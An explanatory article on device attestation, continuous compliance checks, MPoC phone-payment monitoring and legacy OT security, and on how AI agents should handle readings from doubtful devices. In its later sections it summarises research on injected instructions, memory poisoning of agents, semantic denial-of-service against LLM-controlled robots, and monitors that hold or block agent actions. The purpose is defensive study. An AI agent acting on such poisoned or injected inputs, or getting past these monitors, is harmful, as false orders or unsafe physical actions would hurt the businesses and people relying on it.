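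A thermometer warmed by a lamp, or a vehicle tracker that receives false satellite signals, would pass the same checks. The tracker could even put its false position in the location claim of an Entity Attestation Token, and the signature would be valid. Abera and colleagues state that DIAT assumes correct sensor readings and excludes false satellite signals.

After a worker opens a box and finds cable, attestation can still help staff find the cause. If scanner 417 passes attestation, staff have more reason to suspect the labels than the scanner.

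## What do continuous compliance checks add?

Continuous compliance checks shorten how long a company accepts data from a device that has become unsafe. A device's posture is its security condition, such as its patch level, settings, encryption and signs of tampering. Posture validation software compares that condition with a policy before a server accepts the device's connection or data. A continuous compliance check repeats the comparison while the device is in use and changes the device's access when the result changes.

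Attestation can supply some of the evidence for a compliance check, but it mainly covers the software a device started. If a worker turns on debugging or installs an unapproved app at noon, a compliance check can detect the change that afternoon. It cannot detect an intrusion that leaves no trace in what it examines, and on a large fleet it raises many false alarms.

### What the checks examine

NIST's Special Publication 800-207, from 2020, describes zero trust, an approach in which being on the company's network is not enough to give a device access. According to CyberDefenders' *Zero Trust Architecture*, one input to zero trust is a diagnostics system that tracks each device's patch level, approved software, unapproved components and known vulnerabilities. The table gives typical evidence for shop and warehouse devices.

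| Device | What the device reports about itself | What other systems or people can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Till | Versions of its operating system and till software, malware protection, disk encryption | The servers it contacts, card payments that match its sales, broken seals on the case |
| Android scanner | Android version, date of the last security update, installed apps, screen lock, debugging | When it last contacted the management server, which wireless access point it uses |
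| Payment phone | Whether someone has removed Android's or iOS's built-in restrictions, altered the payment app or shared the screen | Missing reports, failed payments, unusual sales volumes |
| Gateway | Software version, running programs, settings | Services visible from outside, messages that enter but never leave |

Attackers and researchers have both forged the security posture that devices report about themselves. Outside observations are harder to forge but often ambiguous. A network monitor can detect that a till has contacted an unfamiliar server, which could mean an intruder or a new software supplier. A scanner that stops reporting may be compromised or may have a flat battery. Attestation falls between the two, because the device supplies the evidence but a protected chip signs it.

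Tills that handle cards are already subject to the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), published by the card industry's standards body, the PCI Security Standards Council. The standard covers vulnerability management, access control and regular monitoring, but its purpose is to protect card data, so a till that meets it can still record sales that never took place.

### From evidence to access

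SP 800-207 divides access control among three pieces of software. The policy engine decides whether a device may reach a resource, such as the stock server. The policy administrator opens or closes the connection. The policy enforcement point sits between the device and the resource and lets through only what the other two have approved.

Suppose a warehouse lets a scanner change stock records only if its last security update is less than 60 days old, debugging is off and it has no unapproved apps. A morning could go as follows:

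1. At 8:00 the management server collects the scanner's report, and a network monitor adds its own observations.
2. The policy engine compares them with the policy, and the scanner passes.
3. The policy administrator gives the scanner an access token, a signed pass that expires after an hour. The enforcement point accepts stock counts that arrive with a valid token.
4. At 11:20 a worker installs a game. The next report lists it, and the policy engine evaluates the scanner again.
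5. The scanner fails, and the policy administrator restricts it. The worker can still look up products but can no longer change stock.

The restriction in the last step follows SP 800-207. Cloudflare's *Everything you need to know about NIST’s new guidance in “SP 1800-35”* quotes it as allowing "only partial access", so a company can respond to a minor failure without stopping work. NIST's draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) uses the same assessment to establish access and to maintain it. The assessment covers the device's health, the user's behavior and the sensitivity of the resource.

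"Compliant" means only that the device meets the company's own policy. NIST's *Architecture and Builds* describes zero trust as a set of principles, with no technical specification to comply with. If the warehouse allowed updates to be a year old, more scanners would pass without being any safer. Old equipment is also an obstacle to zero trust. According to SecurityWeek, NIST warns that a company cannot fully adopt zero trust without replacing its technology wholesale, and suggests running old and new methods side by side during the change.

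Cutting off a scanner leaves its earlier counts in the database. The agent may still use them to order stock that evening unless someone decides how it should treat data from a suspect device.

### How other systems learn of a change

The management server may have recorded that a scanner failed a compliance check while the stock server continues to accept the scanner's token. According to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*, systems that rely on another system's login used to have no way to receive updated security information after the login. Sessions often last days or weeks, long enough for a device to fall out of compliance.

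In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains login standards, announced final versions of three specifications meant to close this gap. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system, the transmitter, sends signed security events to another, the receiver. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) defines events that receivers can use to reduce access for people, devices or automated users (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025).

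One of these events, "device compliance change", signals that a device's compliance status has changed. In the warehouse, the management server would send it to the stock server, which could then refuse the scanner's counts at once instead of waiting for the token to expire. The event may include a reason and the time of the change. But that time is when the device stopped meeting the policy, or when software noticed, and an intruder may have gained access hours earlier.

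Products from different companies also have to support the same events. A December 2025 entry in the OpenID Foundation's *openid/sharedsignals* (2025), the working group's issue tracker, proposed that the rules for compatible products should cover compliance changes. The July version of the foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) includes these changes but does not require support for every event it lists. A retailer that needs the compliance-change event should therefore ask suppliers specifically whether their products support it.

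The rules were still unfinished in September. Reviewers had found points that needed changing, and the working group agreed to make the changes and then restart the reviews, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

### How much false data gets through

Suppose a sensor in a cold store sends a temperature reading every 10 seconds. The company checks the sensor's security posture every 8 hours and gives it access tokens that last an hour. The sensor passes a check at 8:00, and an intruder takes it over a moment later.

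The next check, at 16:00, detects the problem. But if the sensor renewed its token just before the check, the server keeps accepting data until almost 17:00. By then it has accepted up to 9 hours of false data, or 3,240 readings at one every 10 seconds. If intrusions happen at random times, the average is about 4.5 hours, because the next check is 4 hours away on average and the token then has about half an hour left.

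A compliance signal removes most of the last hour in which the server could still accept data. The table shows the maximum amount of data the server could accept with and without a signal that arrives within a minute, assuming the next check always detects the intruder.

| Time between checks | One-hour token, no signal | One-hour token, signal within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 9 hours, 3,240 readings | 8 hours 1 minute, 2,886 readings |
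| 1 hour | 2 hours, 720 readings | 1 hour 1 minute, 366 readings |
| 5 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes, 390 readings | 6 minutes, 36 readings |

The signal prevents only 11% of the false readings when checks run every 8 hours, because no system can send it until a check has failed. It prevents 91% when checks run every 5 minutes. Fast signaling therefore adds little if checks are infrequent.

Even the shortest period in the table may be too long for some agents. A single false count can mislead an agent that orders milk once a day if it arrives just before the agent orders, and a robot can act on a false distance immediately.

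### How many alarms are false

Suppose a company has 10,000 devices and intruders control 10 of them. The company's compliance check detects 90% of compromised devices and wrongly flags 1% of uncompromised ones. The check raises 0.9 × 10 = 9 true alarms and 0.01 × 9,990, or about 100, false ones, so about one alarm in 12 points to a compromised device.

Frequent checks can make this worse. If the errors were independent, three checks a day would produce about 300 false alarms daily, and a check every 5 minutes would produce nearly 29,000. In practice, many of the same devices would fail each time, because problems such as delayed updates can last for days. The missed device may also pass every time, so repeating the same check may not find it.

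A scanner with a delayed update breaks the policy even though nobody has attacked it. A company can reduce disruption by giving such devices a deadline and blocking only those with signs of tampering. It can also seek confirmation from a different source, such as the network monitor. If that source has the same error rates and its errors are independent, both will flag about 8 of the 10 compromised devices and only one sound device. The company then wrongly blocks far fewer devices but misses two compromised ones instead of one.

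Compliance checks need to be independent of each other, as redundant sensors do. Two apps on the same scanner may both read the update date from its operating system, so an intruder who falsifies the date there gives both apps the wrong one.

### Ordinary phones that take card payments

The card industry has some of the most demanding published rules for these checks. Many shops now take payments on ordinary phones and tablets, which the industry calls commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) devices. PCI SSC's standard for them, Mobile Payments on COTS (MPoC), covers contactless cards and PINs typed on the device's screen.

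A phone is not built as a payment terminal, and its owner can install other apps on it. Keysight's *PCI MPoC certification services* explains that such a device has no hardware-backed security guarantee, so the MPoC standard relies on an attestation and monitoring system to check continuously whether the phone is safe enough to process a payment. Keysight, which runs a PCI-recognized test laboratory, says this system is a frequent source of trouble in evaluations.

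The current version of the MPoC standard appears to be 1.1, which PCI SSC published on 26 November 2024. PCI SSC's *PCI Mobile Payments on COTS MPoC Standard version 1.1 now available* lists its changes, including clearer requirements for detecting and responding to compromised phones. In May 2026, PCI SSC's *MPoC SDK Integration Report v1.1 for PCI MPoC v1.x Now Available* (2026) still referred to version 1. According to PCI SSC's *Announcement of Sunset Periods for the PCI SPoC and PCI CPoC Standards* (2026), two older phone-payment standards closed to new products after 31 October, but products already listed remain valid until their listings expire.

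An ebook by Zimperium, which sells monitoring software for phones, sets out the monitoring requirements in an earlier version of MPoC:

- Monitoring covers the payment software from installation to removal.
- Reports describe the current state of the phone, the payment software and any attached equipment, along with security changes since the last report.
- Each report carries protected evidence that it is fresh.
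- The payment software passes attestation at least once every 60 minutes of continuous operation or stops taking payments until it does.
- The phone runs checks for signs of compromise before each PIN entry.
- A result that may require payments to stop does not travel through the phone, where an intruder could suppress it.
- The back end, the remote system that evaluates the reports, can detect that monitoring on the phone has failed.

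The 60-minute rule is useful because an intruder cannot keep a phone in service by blocking its reports. The equivalent for a scanner would be to refuse its stock counts after an hour without a passing check. That would be harsh in a warehouse with poor wireless coverage. MPoC allows offline payments under a separate policy, but the phone must still evaluate its own checks while offline rather than wait until it reconnects.

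Self-evaluation makes the monitoring software on the phone a target. If an intruder compromises it, the effect "may be the same as effectively disabling security checks", according to the standard as quoted by Promon, another security vendor. Laboratories therefore attack the software and score how difficult it is to tamper with, and the software needs at least 25 points to pass.

The back end needs protection, like any other verifier. According to Fime, a testing company, its operator must either have it certified under the card-data standard or let the MPoC laboratory assess it. MPoC version 1.1 dropped a separate validation of the back end's software, one of the main changes listed in Jamieson's *MPoC and Mobile Updates*.

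### How one payment company responds

Adyen, a Dutch payment company, announced MPoC certification in November 2025 (*Secure in-person payments with PCI MPoC certified mobile solutions*). According to Adyen's *Monitoring and attestation*, an unfinished documentation page, software on the phone looks for threats before and during a payment. About once a minute, Adyen's servers collect threat reports from phones. They match each threat to a phone by installation number and stop a payment if they classify the combination as unsafe.

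The response depends on a severity rating. The examples below come from the draft's ratings for live use, which Adyen was still revising.

| Finding | Rating | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Altered payment app, unlocked startup software, active screen sharing | Critical | Cancel the payment and block others until someone fixes the problem |
| Debugging over USB, signs of an intercepted connection | Elevated | The same |
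| Hacking tools | Normal | Cancel the current payment |
| Spyware, unsecured wireless network | Low | Record the finding |

Each threshold is a trade-off between missed intruders and false alarms. A low rating lets a shop keep trading when the evidence is weak, but recording spyware without stopping payments seems lenient. Adyen can also configure the software to detect and report threats without blocking anything. An operations team therefore has to know which findings lead to action, as well as whether a device is monitored.

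Adyen blocks payments if a phone has run for 60 minutes without passing a compliance check. A phone that takes a payment every two minutes could take 30 in that time. Adyen's staff also watch around the clock for falling payment volumes and surges in errors, which gives them evidence that does not depend on any phone's report about itself.

### Do the checks reduce compromise?

No published study appears to have measured how much continuous compliance checks reduce compromise. The public claims come mainly from companies that sell the checks or help products pass them. Zimperium counted 925,000 new malware samples in 2022, 51% more than the year before, and says more than 75 million people use its detection software. Neither figure measures how many phones the software protected. Promon says its products give "complete" compliance with several parts of MPoC, which is a claim about meeting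 requirements.

MPoC's laboratory tests are better evidence, because outsiders attack the product. But they measure how difficult an attack is, not how often attacks succeed in shops. NIST's project built working examples from commercial products, which helps show that the architecture is practical. The project did not compare break-ins at companies with and without the architecture.

The effect of continuous checks would be difficult to measure. Companies that check posture carefully probably also install updates faster, which might explain a lower rate of compromise. They may also find more compromised devices simply because they look for them.

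A retailer could avoid both problems by introducing the checks in a random half of its stores and having specialists examine devices in both halves. With the earlier figures, though, each half of a 10,000-device fleet would contain about five compromised devices. If the checks cut that to two or three in their half, chance could easily explain the difference. A convincing trial would need a much larger fleet or a higher attack rate.

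Continuous compliance checks can find outdated software and unsafe settings, which intruders exploit. How many intrusions this prevents is unknown, so for now the case for the checks rests on how they work.

### Why a compliant device can send false data

A posture policy lists conditions that the people who write it know how to check. If an intruder exploits an unknown flaw and changes values only in memory, the scanner can send false counts while it still has current updates, approved apps and correct settings, so it correctly passes every check on the list.

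False data can also come from someone with permission to use the device. A cashier with a compliant phone can refund an item that nobody returned. Adyen's *Security of the Android Mobile solutions* recommends a screen lock to prevent unauthorized refunds. The lock stops a stranger who picks up the phone, but the cashier can unlock it.

The same guidance calls it "vital" to stop anyone from modifying payment requests between a shop's server and the app on the phone. If an intruder changes a request for $50 to $5, the payment app correctly charges the customer's real card $5. The sales data are then false, even though the phone is sound and passes every posture check.

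A certified payment app may also be separate from the app that records what customers bought. Visa's *PCI MPoC Standard Compliance* describes an arrangement in which Visa's app processes the payment independently of the shop's point-of-sale app. Checks on the whole phone help protect both apps, but Visa's certification covers the payment, and an ordering agent needs the list of products. If the point-of-sale app records 32 cartons of milk when the customer bought two, the payment app will still report the correct amount. Comparing the two apps' records could catch the false sale, even though both came from a compliant phone.

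## What should an agent do with data from a doubtful device?

An agent should act on a doubtful reading only when little would go wrong if the reading were false. Software outside the language model should enforce that limit, because models often use data they have reason to distrust. Before a larger or irreversible action, someone should compare the reading with another source, such as a dipstick measurement when the device reports a tank's level.

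A device is doubtful if it has failed or missed a security check, or if other records contradict it.

### Data that remain after a device is blocked

Suppose a tank gauge passes a check at 6:00 and fails the next one at 14:00. The company blocks the gauge immediately, but the database still holds the eight hours of readings from between the checks, any of which could be false. At 18:00 the agent uses the latest one to decide whether to order fuel.

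A "verified" label attached to a reading at noon is out of date by 14:00. It is safer to store the device's identity and the time with each reading, and to look up the device's check history whenever an agent uses the reading. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) describes a similar problem with permissions. If a system checks them only at startup, an intruder can later exploit a stale "allow" decision.

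False readings can also affect an agent's decisions after the records that contained them are gone, because agents draw general rules from experience. *MemForm* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to restart a failing service only when the service was cut off from live customers. After an attack on the records it learned from, the agent's rule became to restart any failing service. Similarly, a fuel agent might note from a gauge's false readings that a station needs a delivery only every fifth day, and keep the note after a technician has repaired the gauge.

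*MemAudit* (2026) searches for such notes after harm has appeared. It ranks an agent's stored memories by how suspicious they are, and removing the most suspicious substantially reduced the success of attacks in two sets of tests. A company that had recorded which notes used the gauge's readings could look them up instead.

### What has to travel with a reading

An agent should keep each reading together with the device's identity, the time, the device's signature if it has one, and a list of the programs that have handled the reading. It should keep the same information with any value calculated from the reading. If an agent calculates an order from the gauge level and the pump sales, the order is only as reliable as the less reliable of the two.

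*SPA* (2026), a security design for agents that keep data between tasks, applies this rule to text. A summary of an untrusted email remains untrusted, however much the agent processes it. Without this rule, an agent could copy a doubtful level reading into a note and later treat the note as its own reliable work. *Trident* (2026) prevents this by treating everything earlier agent tasks wrote as untrusted when a new task begins.

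*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that software also has to track what influenced a choice. Suppose a manager has approved two order sizes, 3,000 and 7,000 gallons, and the agent picks one based on the gauge reading. The number 7,000 comes from a trusted list, but a false reading can still cause the agent to pick it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews several labeling systems and finds that labels which follow data through every operation often mark too much as untrusted. One doubtful gauge could cause a forecast for 200 stations to be labeled untrusted, along with every order based on it. Recalculating the forecast without that gauge is better than ignoring the label.

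Another way to limit the harm from a doubtful device is to restrict which fields its data can change. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) labels each value that reaches a robot's planner with the place where it entered the system, though the label does not show whether the value is correct. A policy lists the sources that may change each field. For example, a trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but only an operator or supervisor may change its destination. In a fuel-ordering system, the gauge could influence the quantity but not the supplier, the delivery address or the tank's safe capacity. A false reading could then cause an order of the wrong size but could not send the truck to a different address.

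### A warning to the model or a rule outside it

The simplest way to use a device's status is to put it in the prompt, but a warning about a gauge may not change the agent's order. Reliability labels barely changed how often models adopted false search results. The models in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* made almost no use of numerical sensor data, and a model with that weakness can't reliably discount a reading by the right amount.

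A separate program can enforce the limit regardless of the model's output. Chepuri and Srivastava's program compares each proposed action with a mission that an operator has signed. In a small preliminary test of injected instructions, two models followed an injected change to the mission in 109 of 240 attack trials, and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions. A false position that left the robot within its signed mission would be harder to stop this way.

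Strict rules can also block a lot of legitimate work. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that can release, refuse or hold an agent's action. While the monitor holds an action, the agent continues with a temporary copy of the files or a stand-in reply. A person or a second language model decides later, when more evidence is available but before the action becomes irreversible.

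On a benchmark of injected instructions, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without protection. When the monitor blocked every action its policy could not approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, with no measurable gain in security.

Holding the order works well for fuel. If the supplier accepts orders until 22:00, an order prepared at 18:00 can wait up to four hours while someone measures the tank.

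### What the joint guidance advises

Security agencies from several countries have published two sets of guidance relevant to these rules. In the first, published in December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They argue that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible data. A fuel agent could therefore propose a delivery, but it should not control the valve that prevents overfilling.

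Their practical advice includes:

- Set safe operating bounds for equipment.
- Where AI changes control logic, use safety thresholds or alternative sensors to bring in a person.
- Send data out of the OT network to the AI system, without giving that system a permanent connection back in.
- Decide in advance when to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

The last item needs care when the data are false. The guidance's example of a reason to switch is that the AI system's outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. But conventional automation that reads the same false gauge will make the same mistake, as the protection program at Natanz did, so the company has to change the data source as well as the software.

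The second document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, was published on 1 May 2026. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and keep some functions working when others fail. They should consider how far they can trust a data source, but should also have constraints they cannot override. System designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval. This matters with false data because an agent that accepts a false reading will not notice anything unusual to refer to a person.

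Neither document specifies how much fuel an agent may order when a gauge fails its check. A company has to work that out for its own equipment.

### Rules for a fuel-ordering agent

Consider again the station whose tank safely holds 9,000 gallons and which sells 2,000 a day. The agent orders when the level falls below 5,000, for delivery the next evening. Before each decision, a program outside the model calculates:

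expected level = last dipstick level + deliveries since then − pump sales since then

The program then compares this figure with the gauge. The limits below are invented.

| Condition of the gauge | What the agent may order | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| It passed its latest check and is within 200 gallons of the expected level | Enough to fill the tank | Approve only unusual orders |
| It failed or missed a check but is within 200 gallons of the expected level | One delivery of up to 4,000 gallons | Measure the tank before a larger or second order |
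| It differs from the expected level by more than 200 gallons, whatever its check result | Nothing until the supplier's deadline, then only an amount that fits both levels | Measure the tank and approve a corrected order |

Evidence that contradicts a device's reading outweighs a passed compliance check, because an uncompromised gauge can receive a false input and a check can miss an intruder. The second row has a cap because an intruder on the station's network could have changed both the gauge reading and the sales records so that they matched.

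Suppose the gauge shows 8,000 gallons and the expected level is 4,000. An agent that trusted the gauge would order nothing. Under these rules, the agent holds the order and asks the manager to measure the tank with a dipstick. If the dipstick shows 4,000, she approves an order for 7,000.

If nobody answers by the deadline, the program uses the lower figure to decide whether to order and the higher one to decide how much. The lower figure, 4,000, is below 5,000, so an order is due. If the higher figure is right, the tank will hold 6,000 gallons when the truck arrives, so the program orders 3,000, the most that would fit.

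That amount fits if the gauge is right. If the expected level is right, the tank will hold 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 gallons after the delivery, enough for two and a half days. The station pays for an extra delivery, but it doesn't run out of fuel or receive more than it can store.

The method also works when the gauge reads too low. With 3,000 gallons on the gauge and an expected level of 7,000, the program orders 4,000, which fits in the tank whichever figure is right. But the method assumes the true level lies between the two figures. If an intruder makes both figures too low, the order may not fit, so the driver should still measure the tank before unloading.

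The calculation should start from a dipstick measurement, not the previous night's gauge reading. Otherwise an intruder could inflate the reading by another 200 gallons every night without exceeding the tolerance, and the gauge would be 2,000 gallons too high after ten nights. Even errors of 10 gallons a day in the pump records would add up to the whole tolerance in 20 days, so staff need to take a dipstick measurement more often than that.

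Approval helps only if the approver adds evidence, so the approval form should require the dipstick measurement. In July, ASD (2026) repeated the advice to set clear approval points for higher-risk activities and stressed human oversight where an agent's actions may affect operational systems.

### Finding and redoing past decisions

When a gauge fails a check, the company should review every decision that used its readings since the last check it passed. If the last dipstick measurement that agreed with the gauge is older than that check, the review should start from the measurement instead, because the check may have missed an intruder.

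Suppose the gauge starts reading 4,000 gallons too high on Monday, when the tank holds 4,000. The agent orders nothing on Monday or Tuesday evening. The gauge fails a check late on Tuesday, when 2,000 gallons are left in the tank. The company is too late to correct Monday's decision but can still reverse Tuesday's and order 9,000 gallons. The truck then arrives on Wednesday evening as the tank runs out. Without the review, the agent would order a day later and the station would have nothing to sell on Thursday.

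A log of orders would not contain either mistake, since the agent placed no order. The log therefore has to include decisions to do nothing, with the input values, the time and the reasons.

Ordinary agent logs often lack the detail needed to trace bad data to its exact source. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, describe a research agent that gave a wrong answer because of a poisoned document. Its log showed the task, the plan and the web pages visited. An analyst could use it to trace the error to the agent's document store, but not to a specific file.

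The program contained 1,895 places where outside data could have entered, and the log could be used to rule out only 377 of them. Examining the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours. Cai and colleagues built a tool that found the entry point in all eight incidents they studied. It works for programs whose developers fixed the order of steps, but not for agents that choose their next step. Their simpler advice to developers, which would help with both kinds, is to have the program record input values at the point where data enter. An investigator can then identify the poisoned file or, with a doubtful device, the false reading.

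CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity that staff can distinguish from those of people and other machines.

Decisions based on a false reading are harder to redo than to find. A language model's answers vary between runs, so a different order after the reading is corrected does not prove that the false reading mattered. The company can run the model several times with each value, or use a fixed formula for the comparison. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, finds that most systems focus on detecting or blocking bad actions. It identifies recovery, including rolling back changes and replaying work from a safe point, as the remaining challenge.

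### False readings that satisfy every rule

Provenance rules can guarantee some things about an agent's actions. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define four properties that a secure agent should have:

- It acts only on instructions from authorized users.
- Data reach only the tools and recipients that the rules allow.
- Irrelevant material does not change its judgments.
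- Its tools do only what their documentation describes.

None of the 11 defenses examined fully provides all four. The rules on data flow are among the easiest to enforce, because software can compare an email address or a payment amount with a list. No existing technique can guarantee sound judgment when the agent must read untrusted data to make a decision.

A false fuel level can get past even a system with all four properties. It contains no instructions, it follows an approved path to the ordering tool, and the tool works as documented. It is also relevant to the decision, since ordering nothing would be correct if the tank really held 8,000 gallons.

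Signed records of tool calls have a similar limit. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a design in which the program that runs an agent's tools signs a receipt for each call with a key that the model never sees. The receipt includes the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. Another program checks the agent's statements against these receipts. In a test of 1,800 constructed answers, it caught 91% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound answers.

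Receipts would expose an agent that reported 4,000 gallons after the tool had returned 8,000. But Basu states that a compromised tool produces a valid receipt for wrong data, and the same would apply to a compromised gauge behind a tool that works correctly. Receipts still help establish what the agent received and when, which is useful when redoing decisions. A hash does not reveal the original value, so the company has to keep the output as well.

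Limits on actions fill part of this gap, provided they measure the right thing. In *Stable but Unsafe*, Eslami and Yu (2026) simulated a vehicle in which an AI agent adjusts the steering controller's feedback gains, which determine how strongly the controller corrects an error. A standard safety check accepts any gains that make a disturbance eventually die out.

Eslami and Yu tried 1,000 random changes and found gains that passed this check but could initially amplify a disturbance by a factor of 244, compared with about three for the normal gains. The peak came one second after the change, too soon for a person to intervene.

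Authenticating the connection would stop an intruder from replacing the gains on their way to the controller, but it would still let through bad gains from a genuine agent that had been deceived. Eslami and Yu therefore propose testing the effect of the gains and rejecting any that could amplify a disturbance too much.

They also simulated gains that changed slightly every second. Each new set passed the check until the vehicle became unstable after 138 seconds. A limit on the size of each fuel order has the same weakness, since an agent could place several orders that are each within the limit. The limit should apply to the level the tank would reach after all outstanding deliveries.

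### Can an attacker exploit the fallback?

Someone who cannot falsify a gauge's readings may still be able to make it fail its checks, for example by blocking its reports. If the company then stops all orders from that station, the tank can run dry without the attacker sending any false readings.

The problem is worst where stopping is harmful, as with robots that halt when they hear a false safety warning. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) points out that filtering out words such as "stop" would also block genuine warnings. Other defenses changed the form of the disruption, so that robots kept acknowledging the alerts or waited instead of stopping outright. Hempel and colleagues' design is not intended to cover attacks that merely prevent an agent from working.

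A fuel station has a cheaper fallback, which is to have staff measure the tank. Suppose this takes ten minutes of staff time and costs $5, while a day without gasoline costs $600 in lost profit. Measuring is worthwhile if it prevents a dry day more than once in 120 times. The attacker can still make every station spend the $5, but that is far less harmful than controlling the orders.

The fallback works only if it does not depend on anything the attacker has disabled. An attacker could also disable the gauge so that the agent relies on sales records that are already false. The cap on orders should therefore stay in place during the fallback, and the dipstick measurement should reach the approver without passing through the station's computer.

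When hundreds of gauges fail together, it is safer to keep the limits in place and send staff first to the stations with the lowest expected levels. The most likely cause may be a fault in the verifier, and managers will want to suspend the checks. But if a policy did this automatically, an attacker could get the checks suspended by making more devices fail. A gauge should return to normal use only after it passes a check and its reading agrees with a dipstick. If it keeps failing, someone should find out why.

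## What protects data from devices that cannot be checked?

A company can put a device it cannot check on a separate network, have a gateway sign its data, monitor its traffic, send its readings out through a one-way link, and install a second sensor for the most important readings. Most of these measures make it harder for an intruder to reach the device or alter its messages. Only the second sensor gives an AI agent independent evidence about what the device measures.

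Suppose a food warehouse has a cold store with a controller from 2009. The controller reads a thermometer, runs the compressor and sends out the temperature every 10 seconds. An agent uses the temperature to schedule repairs and decide whether the food is fit to ship.

### Why old controllers cannot attest

The controller has no protected chip to hold a key, so it cannot sign evidence about its software. The warehouse cannot add a program to check its security posture either. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) explains that security software can slow down old, low-power equipment. Makers also often tie the application so closely to the operating system that owners cannot install other software, and warranties often forbid it.

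The controller sends its readings over Modbus, a common industrial protocol with no built-in authentication or encryption (*Cyber security of OT networks*, 2025), so anyone on the same network can send a temperature that appears to come from the controller. The warehouse installed the controller in 2009, and a secure version of Modbus did not appear until 2018 (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0*, 2026).

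Secure versions of some other protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few operators use them. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors to find out why. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports the findings, which CISA published in February 2026. Upgrading a component could cost as much as the component itself. Operators found certificates hard to manage and feared that an expired one would block a critical safety message. They also worried that slow devices could not sign protection messages in time, because some must arrive within 3 milliseconds. Signing time is not a problem for a cold store that reports every 10 seconds.

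These problems get worse as devices age. Companies typically replace office computers after three to five years but keep production machines for 10 to 15 years or longer, according to Sain and colleagues. Installing an update may mean stopping the equipment, so owners put it off. In *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) found devices with critical flaws still unpatched years after the flaws became public. They suspect that owners are afraid of interrupting operations.

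Nobody appears to have counted the devices that cannot attest. Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 OT devices on the public internet, but their count measures exposure, includes some decoys, and leaves out every device behind a working firewall. CISA gives no number but writes that "Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption". In *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), a note for water utilities, WaterISAC expects the industry to work around insecure protocols for decades.

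### Network separation

The warehouse can put the controller on its own small network, behind a firewall that lets it communicate only with a gateway. CISA considers this kind of separation one of the most effective security controls in operational technology. An infected laptop can reach all 40 controllers if they share one network, but only five if the warehouse divides them into eight separate networks of five.

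Separation doesn't protect a controller from an intruder who is already inside its group. Rodda and Mavroudis call the perimeter a single point of failure, because an intruder who gets through it finds devices with no defenses of their own. An attack can also bypass the perimeter through an infected laptop or memory stick that a technician plugs in, or through an unsecured radio link that is missing from the network diagram.

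Complete isolation would close more of these routes, but the agent would then receive no temperature readings. Any connection for the agent creates a gap in that isolation, so the company has to decide what may pass through it.

### What a gateway's signature shows

Sain and colleagues reviewed earlier designs for gateways that give old devices a modern, authenticated connection, and found none that focused on security. They built their own and tested it on a simulated production line, where a small computer acted as an insecure temperature controller. Data took less than 2.6 milliseconds from end to end, and the gateway's own processing took 21 microseconds on average. That is fast enough for most purposes, but it doesn't show how well the gateway resists attack.

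Suppose the compressor is failing and the cold store has warmed to 9 °C. Someone wants the agent to ship the food anyway, so they make the temperature appear to be 3 °C. The warehouse's gateway signs each reading it receives, together with the time and the controller's network address. The signature's effect depends on where the falsification happens.

| Where someone falsifies the temperature | What the gateway receives | What happens to the signature |
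|---|---|---|
| At the thermometer, with an ice pack | 3 °C | Valid |
| In the controller's memory | 3 °C | Valid |
| On the cable between the controller and the gateway | 3 °C | Valid |
| Inside the gateway, before signing | 9 °C | Valid |
| After the gateway has signed | 9 °C | Invalid, so the agent's software can reject the reading |

In the first three rows, the gateway's signed record is true, because the gateway did receive a reading of 3 °C from that address at that time. The signature confirms only that the gateway received the reading, so the record can be true even though the cold store is at 9 °C.

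The warehouse can shorten the unprotected connection between the controller and the gateway by putting the gateway in the controller's locked cabinet. It should also record the source of each reading as "received by the gateway from the controller's address". If a reading is labeled only "authenticated", people and software that use it later may treat the controller as checked.

A modern gateway can attest to the software it runs, which makes it harder to change that software unnoticed. But an intruder who controls a shared gateway can falsify the readings of every device behind it. For this reason, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the NCSC, the British cybersecurity agency, published in January 2026 with partners in six other countries, describes gateways as high-value targets. It advises owners to update them regularly and replace them before the maker's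 support ends.

### Monitoring the traffic

A monitor can receive a copy of the network traffic without sending anything to the controller. This matters because an ordinary security scan queries each device, which can knock old ones offline.

CISA describes two ways to use the copied traffic. Software can learn what is normal and look for deviations, or engineers can specify what the equipment may validly do and have software flag anything else. CISA also suggests monitoring how often each device sends messages, which can expose an impostor even when nobody can interpret the contents.

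The cold-store controller should send 360 readings an hour. If an intruder adds a false reading after each true one, the monitor counts 720 and raises an alarm. If the intruder blocks the true readings and sends false ones on the same schedule, the count stays at 360.

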